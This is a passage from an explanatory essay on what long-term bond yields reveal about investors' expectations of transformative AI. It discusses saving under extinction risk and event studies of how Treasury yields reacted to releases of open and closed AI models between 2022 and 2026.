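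Many large holders of long bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, buy them to match payments they have promised decades ahead, not to act on a forecast. They would need a very strong view on AI to leave those payments unhedged.

Chow and colleagues support their reliance on market prices with examples such as the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, after which the economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had risen by 461% and correctly guessed that the bomb contained lithium. Traders in that case could expect to profit within months by working out something that had already happened. Forecasting the economy of 2050 is a different skill, and Chow and colleagues list tests of markets at long horizons as future work. They also note that if yields turn out to have been too low, no test can show whether investors misjudged AI or the model linking growth to yields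 is faulty.

People can also act on this belief by borrowing long-term at a fixed rate, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow now and spend the money on AI safety. This works only at close to the government's borrowing rate, which few people or charities can get. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he himself pays only enough into his retirement account to get his employer's matching contribution, and that his biggest change was switching his research from monetary policy to AI.

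A market in long-run growth itself would remove much of the guesswork. Chow and colleagues would like bonds or contracts whose payments depend on GDP decades from now. Halperin says he regularly searches for a market on when advanced AI will arrive and has found none with a long horizon. The best he knows of is a contract on whether an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

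### Do people who expect doom save less?

The second premise implies that fear of extinction raises interest rates, but some readers doubt that people behave this way. A card player who is losing badly plays as if the one card that could save the game is coming next, because their choices don't matter otherwise. By the same reasoning, someone who fears a catastrophe should plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen, when they will still have to repay their debts.

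This reasoning suits a player who cares only about winning, but a saver also cares about what she consumes this year, which she enjoys whatever happens next. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she can spend $10 for certain and has to repay it only half the time. She would gain from borrowing at any rate below 100%. The card player's logic still limits how much she borrows, because repaying a large debt would make next year miserable if she survives.

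Studies of people whose life expectancy changed mostly support the reply. Besides the evidence on AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease, an experiment in Malawi gave accurate survival estimates to people who had been too pessimistic about their chances. They then invested more in farming and livestock. Individual death is an imperfect model for extinction, though, because someone who dies can leave savings to their children.

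The objection matters more to forecasters who think extinction is likely. In the model with Cotra's timelines, only 15% of arrivals of transformative AI end in extinction. If investors ignored those futures, the 30-year yield would still be about 2.8 percentage points above the level without AI, compared with 3.1 points if they took them into account. But if nearly every arrival would end in extinction and investors planned only for survival, yields would stay at the no-AI level however soon AI would arrive, so a forecaster who holds that view could learn nothing about timing from low yields.

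## Measuring how bond yields react to new AI models

Central banks, government deficits and company borrowing all affect bond yields, so the level of yields is weak evidence of what investors expect of AI. An event study, which here means measuring how yields change when AI news arrives, may provide better evidence. Andrews and Farboodi used this method on US government bonds and found that yields fall around the release of major AI models. By contrast, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth.

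### How an event study works

An event study has four steps:

1. Choose dates on which relevant news arrived, using a rule that ignores what the market did.
2. For each date, measure how much the yield changed between a day shortly before it and a day shortly after. The days in between are the event window.
3. Average these changes over all the dates. Unrelated news raises yields in some windows and lowers them in others, so much of it cancels out.
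4. Pick the same number of dates at random, called placebo dates, and calculate their average in the same way. Repeat this thousands of times. If very few random sets give an average as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Government bonds suit this method better than shares, whose prices also move when investors change their forecasts of dividends. The method fails if the chosen events regularly coincide with something else that moves yields.

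Many release dates are necessary because yields also move a lot for other reasons. According to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Treasury Yield Spikes Back Above 5%* (2026), the ten-year yield rose by 0.132 percentage points on 1 December 2026, as oil prices jumped. Suppose yields typically change by 0.06 points a day, up or down at random. Over a window of 30 trading days, they would typically move by about 0.33 points. Even the average change across 30 separate windows would typically differ from the true effect of the new models by about 0.06 points, so an average fall of 0.1 points would not be far outside the noise.

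### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, 16 of them in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi included major updates to the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose these companies because their models appear most consistently near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

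The windows for measuring yields cover 15 or 30 trading days (three or six weeks) on each side of a model's release. They start before the release because outsiders often see a model early. For example, the evaluation group METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

These windows overlap heavily. The sample has roughly 800 trading days, so an average day falls inside more than two of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this with a regression on daily yield changes. They assume that every release has the same effect on a given day of its window, such as the third day afterwards, and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. If a day comes three days after one release and five days before another, the regression treats that day's change as the sum of two effects plus noise. It finds the daily effects that best fit the whole sample and adds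 them up across the window. If releases differ in their effects, the result is a blend of them, but Andrews and Farboodi consider this better than no correction.

### What happened to yields

Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after a new AI model's release. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so inflation alone does not explain the change.

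Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to judge whether this could be luck. Their permutation test draws 5,000 sets of placebo dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. It treats release dates within a year as random, which would be wrong if one company's release prompts its rivals to hurry. Their time-shift test moves the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for clusters of releases, but it assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight most recent dates.

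Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if model releases had no effect. Andrews and Farboodi also adjust for having tested many maturities and two kinds of bond, since one of those tests could easily give a striking result by chance.

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so Andrews and Farboodi also sort them by how forecasters reacted. They use a Metaculus question on when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on several tests of knowledge. Over the 15-day window around each release, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The table gives the adjusted p-values.

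| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all 30 releases together is moderate. Doubling the smaller p-value, a simple adjustment for trying two window lengths, gives 0.078 under the permutation test. For the releases that brought forecasts forward, the same adjustment gives 0.014, a result much harder to attribute to chance. Yields barely moved around the releases that pushed forecasts back.

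Releases that brought forecasts forward by more tended to lower yields by more over the 15-day windows, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. Over the 30-day windows, the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few unusual dates drive the result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, and the panic probably lowered yields. Leaving out any single date changes little, but without certain sets of two or three dates, the fall in yields is no longer statistically significant. The fall at long maturities remains significant after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the placebo dates come from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

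The effect on shares is less clear. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, whose chips several of these companies use, moved much differently around releases than around placebo dates. A new model that changed investors' view of the economy decades ahead would probably also change their view of Nvidia, but share prices are much noisier than bond yields, so a real effect on Nvidia could be hard to detect.

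### Translating yields into beliefs

To work out what investors might have changed their minds about, Andrews and Farboodi look at forward rates. In a simplified model with one representative consumer, the forward rate from year 10 to year T changes by

Δd + γΔg − ½γ²(T − 10)Δs²,

where d is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters), g is expected growth and s is the standard deviation of beliefs about long-run growth. Changes in d or g move all these forward rates by the same amount. A change in uncertainty tilts them instead.

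Forward rates on inflation-linked bonds fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates, and by nearly the same amount at all maturities. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. If only expected annual growth changed, each release lowered it by 0.098/2, or 0.049 percentage points, with γ at 2. If only the annual chance of an extreme outcome changed, each release lowered it by 0.098 percentage points.

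Many combinations of beliefs would give the same result. For example, investors could have raised their growth forecast by 0.05 points while cutting their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 points. The same yields are therefore consistent with investors becoming more optimistic about growth and less worried about extinction.

Whether falling yields are consistent with faster expected growth also depends on the economic model's assumptions. As earlier sections explain, yields can fall while investors expect faster growth if AI leaves bond buyers poorer, makes the rich save more or strengthens the government's finances. PIMCO bases its view of neutral rates partly on the observed falls in yields. These falls fit poorly with another theory, that good news about AI raises rates by making companies want to invest more.

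### Why the effects do not add up

Multiplying by 30 releases gives a total fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Neither is believable. Investors who in 2022 expected consumption per person to grow by 2% a year would now expect about 0.5%, while economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues still forecast output growth of 2.5%.

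The annual chance of an extreme outcome cannot fall below zero, so it must have been at least 2.93% in November 2022. That implies at least a 45% chance that extinction or boundless wealth would arrive 10 to 30 years later. Chow and colleagues studied yields from the same period and concluded that investors did not expect anything like this.

Part of the problem is that the calculation averages changes over overlapping 30-day windows, so the total counts an average day's change more than twice. A rough correction would reduce the totals to about 0.6 and 1.3 points, which are still large.

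Yields may also climb back between releases. Suppose each release lowers yields by 0.1 points, and traders know one comes about every 27 trading days but not exactly when. If yields stayed flat on the other 26 days, anyone could profit by buying bonds and waiting for the next release. Yields should therefore drift up by about 0.004 points on each day without a release, which cancels the falls over time. An event study would still find a fall of 0.1 points around the average release, even though investors' long-run beliefs hadn't changed. The effect per release therefore shows which way yields react, but multiplying it by the number of releases does not show how far beliefs have moved.

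### Doom and bliss cannot explain everything

If investors changed only their estimate of how likely extinction or boundless wealth is, the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would rise or fall by the same percentage. Suppose an ordinary bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $64, and an inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in today's money costs $80, so the ratio of their prices is 0.8. If the chance that nobody will want the money rises from zero to 10%, each bond loses a tenth of its value. They then cost $57.60 and $72, and the ratio is still 0.8. The ratio can change only if investors change their minds about the futures in which money still matters.

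Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio rose at long maturities around model releases. The rise is marginally significant from nine years and more significant at longer maturities. They therefore reject the idea that doom or bliss alone explains the changes in yields. Ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors came to expect lower long-run inflation.

This test is weaker than it sounds, because a lower chance of doom or bliss could still explain the entire fall in real yields if the releases also lowered expected inflation for some other reason. The change in expected inflation also does not closely match the Metaculus split. Breakeven inflation fell at every maturity around releases that moved forecasts later, and only at longer maturities around those that moved them earlier.

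### How the interpretation changed

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) concluded in the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* that new models had led investors to lower their growth expectations, their estimate of existential risk, or both. The September 2025 version has the same title as the current one and a similar conclusion. It covers 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and includes the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yields fell more around the 2023 releases than around the 2024 ones.

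MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* quotes Andrews, who had thought growth expectations might rise, as finding the result "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers, and added that the study had no specific evidence for this. (The article reports that bond prices fell. In fact yields fell, so prices rose.)

The estimate per release has halved since September 2025, when Andrews and Farboodi put the fall in the chance of an extreme outcome at 0.208 points a year, or the fall in expected growth at 0.104 points with γ at 2. That version used ordinary Treasury bonds of up to ten years, with forward rates from the fourth year onwards. The July 2026 version uses inflation-linked bonds and starts at the tenth year, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The difference still shows how much the conversion of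 yields into beliefs depends on technical choices.

The current version is also less definite about what investors think. It concludes that they take transformative AI seriously but leaves open whether they expect more growth or less. This change is sensible because the same fall in yields can imply either belief, depending on which of several reasonable models of saving is used.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) also measured the size of yield changes regardless of direction, and found it was no larger around releases than at other times. If each release brought a big surprise, good or bad, yields should have moved more than usual. A consistent shift of 0.1 points would barely affect this measure, because yields typically move by several times as much over a window anyway. The evidence therefore fits many small shifts in the same direction much better than a few large shocks.

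The 2025 version mainly used a Metaculus question about a weaker form of general AI, and forecasts of its arrival moved earlier around model releases. Forecasts on a more demanding question showed no clear movement, but the 2026 version uses that question to sort the releases. The p-values do not account for the choice of question, so a little extra doubt about the split is reasonable.

### Open and closed models

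Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the study with a wider set of models. Nearly all the models in the original sample are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it. Björkegren added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. He also developed the regression for overlapping windows that Andrews and Farboodi later adopted.

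By 15 trading days after the release of a closed model, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to its trend, while after the release of an open model it had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. Inflation-linked yields showed the same pattern at a little over half the size. When all 47 releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

Open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and Chinese companies are more likely to release their models openly, so Björkegren checked whether these differences explained the contrast. Neither a model's Arena score nor its distance from the best available model made a consistent difference. Among open models, it did not matter whether the developer was Chinese.

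The contrast between open and closed models is hard to explain as a reaction to progress in AI. Both use much the same technology, so news about either should change expectations of growth or extinction in a similar way. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who gets the gains. Profits from closed models go to fewer companies, while open models let many ordinary firms build their own AI systems. Those firms may borrow to do it, which would push yields up.

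The gap between open and closed releases is more reliable than either result on its own. An average day in Björkegren's sample falls inside about two windows, so few days are left for estimating the normal trend. If the estimated trend is off by 0.003 points a day, both results shift by about 0.09 points in the same direction, but the gap stays the same. A measured fall of 0.15 and rise of 0.13 could then be a true fall of 0.24 and rise of 0.04. In Björkegren's own checks, the gap was also the most robust result, and the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend.

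His results also conflict with the Metaculus split. When he sorted all 47 releases by whether forecasts moved earlier or later, he found no meaningful difference in yields. If open and closed releases have opposite effects, mixing them would obscure a difference that exists only among closed models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result became less significant, as it should if open models push yields up.

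### Bad news, leaks and the rise in 2026

If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 disappointing releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases and 1.3 points around the other 17.

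This is weak evidence, because the probability has been above 95% since autumn 2023, leaving it almost no room to rise, and 11 of the 13 disappointing releases came in 2024 or 2025. Noise is a simpler explanation. If yields move by 0.06 points a day at random, the average of 13 windows is typically off by about 0.09 points, so a true rise of 0.1 points could easily go unnoticed.

The timing is harder to explain. In the July 2026 version, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, compared with two to five in the 2025 version. Early testers might account for a lead of about a week, but two or three weeks would require larger leaks or something else that tends to happen before releases.

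A narrower window picks up less unrelated news. Lustig and colleagues report that the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in a three-day window around 17 model releases and by 0.090 points in a fifteen-day window. If most of the fall happens within three days, the releases are a more plausible cause than a slower trend.

Since the sample ended, yields have instead risen. The ten-year yield was 5.09% on 3 December 2026, 0.99 points higher than a year earlier, according to *US-Staatsanleihen*. *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5% ahead of November* (More, 2026) reports that it was 5.056% later that day and that the 30-year yield was 5.403%. Much of the recent upward pressure had no obvious connection to AI. Oil prices had jumped, and traders fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates on 9 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism,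 Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

The 2026 rise in yields does not refute the event study, which compares yields around releases with yields at other times and leaves out the overall trend. But it does make the trend harder to interpret. The minimum-probability formula treats a higher yield as a sign that investors think transformative AI is more likely. If news of faster progress lowers yields, as it seems to have done up to 2025, then applying the formula to the 2026 rise would attribute the increase to AI while AI news was pushing yields down. Yields could have risen despite this effect only if investors treat ordinary progress differently from a coming explosion in growth, or if other forces caused the rise.

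Researchers could run a new test on the models released in 2026, provided they choose the companies, the forecast question and the window before looking at the yields. With the same random noise of 0.06 points a day, 16 releases and 15-day windows, the average would be off by about 0.08 points, so one year of releases would be too few to confirm a fall of 0.1. With three-day windows, it would be off by only about 0.026 points, so a fall of 0.066 should be visible if it is real, unless the news leaks out earlier. Researchers should also test open-weight releases separately, since a pooled average could be close to zero if the two kinds of release move yields in opposite directions.
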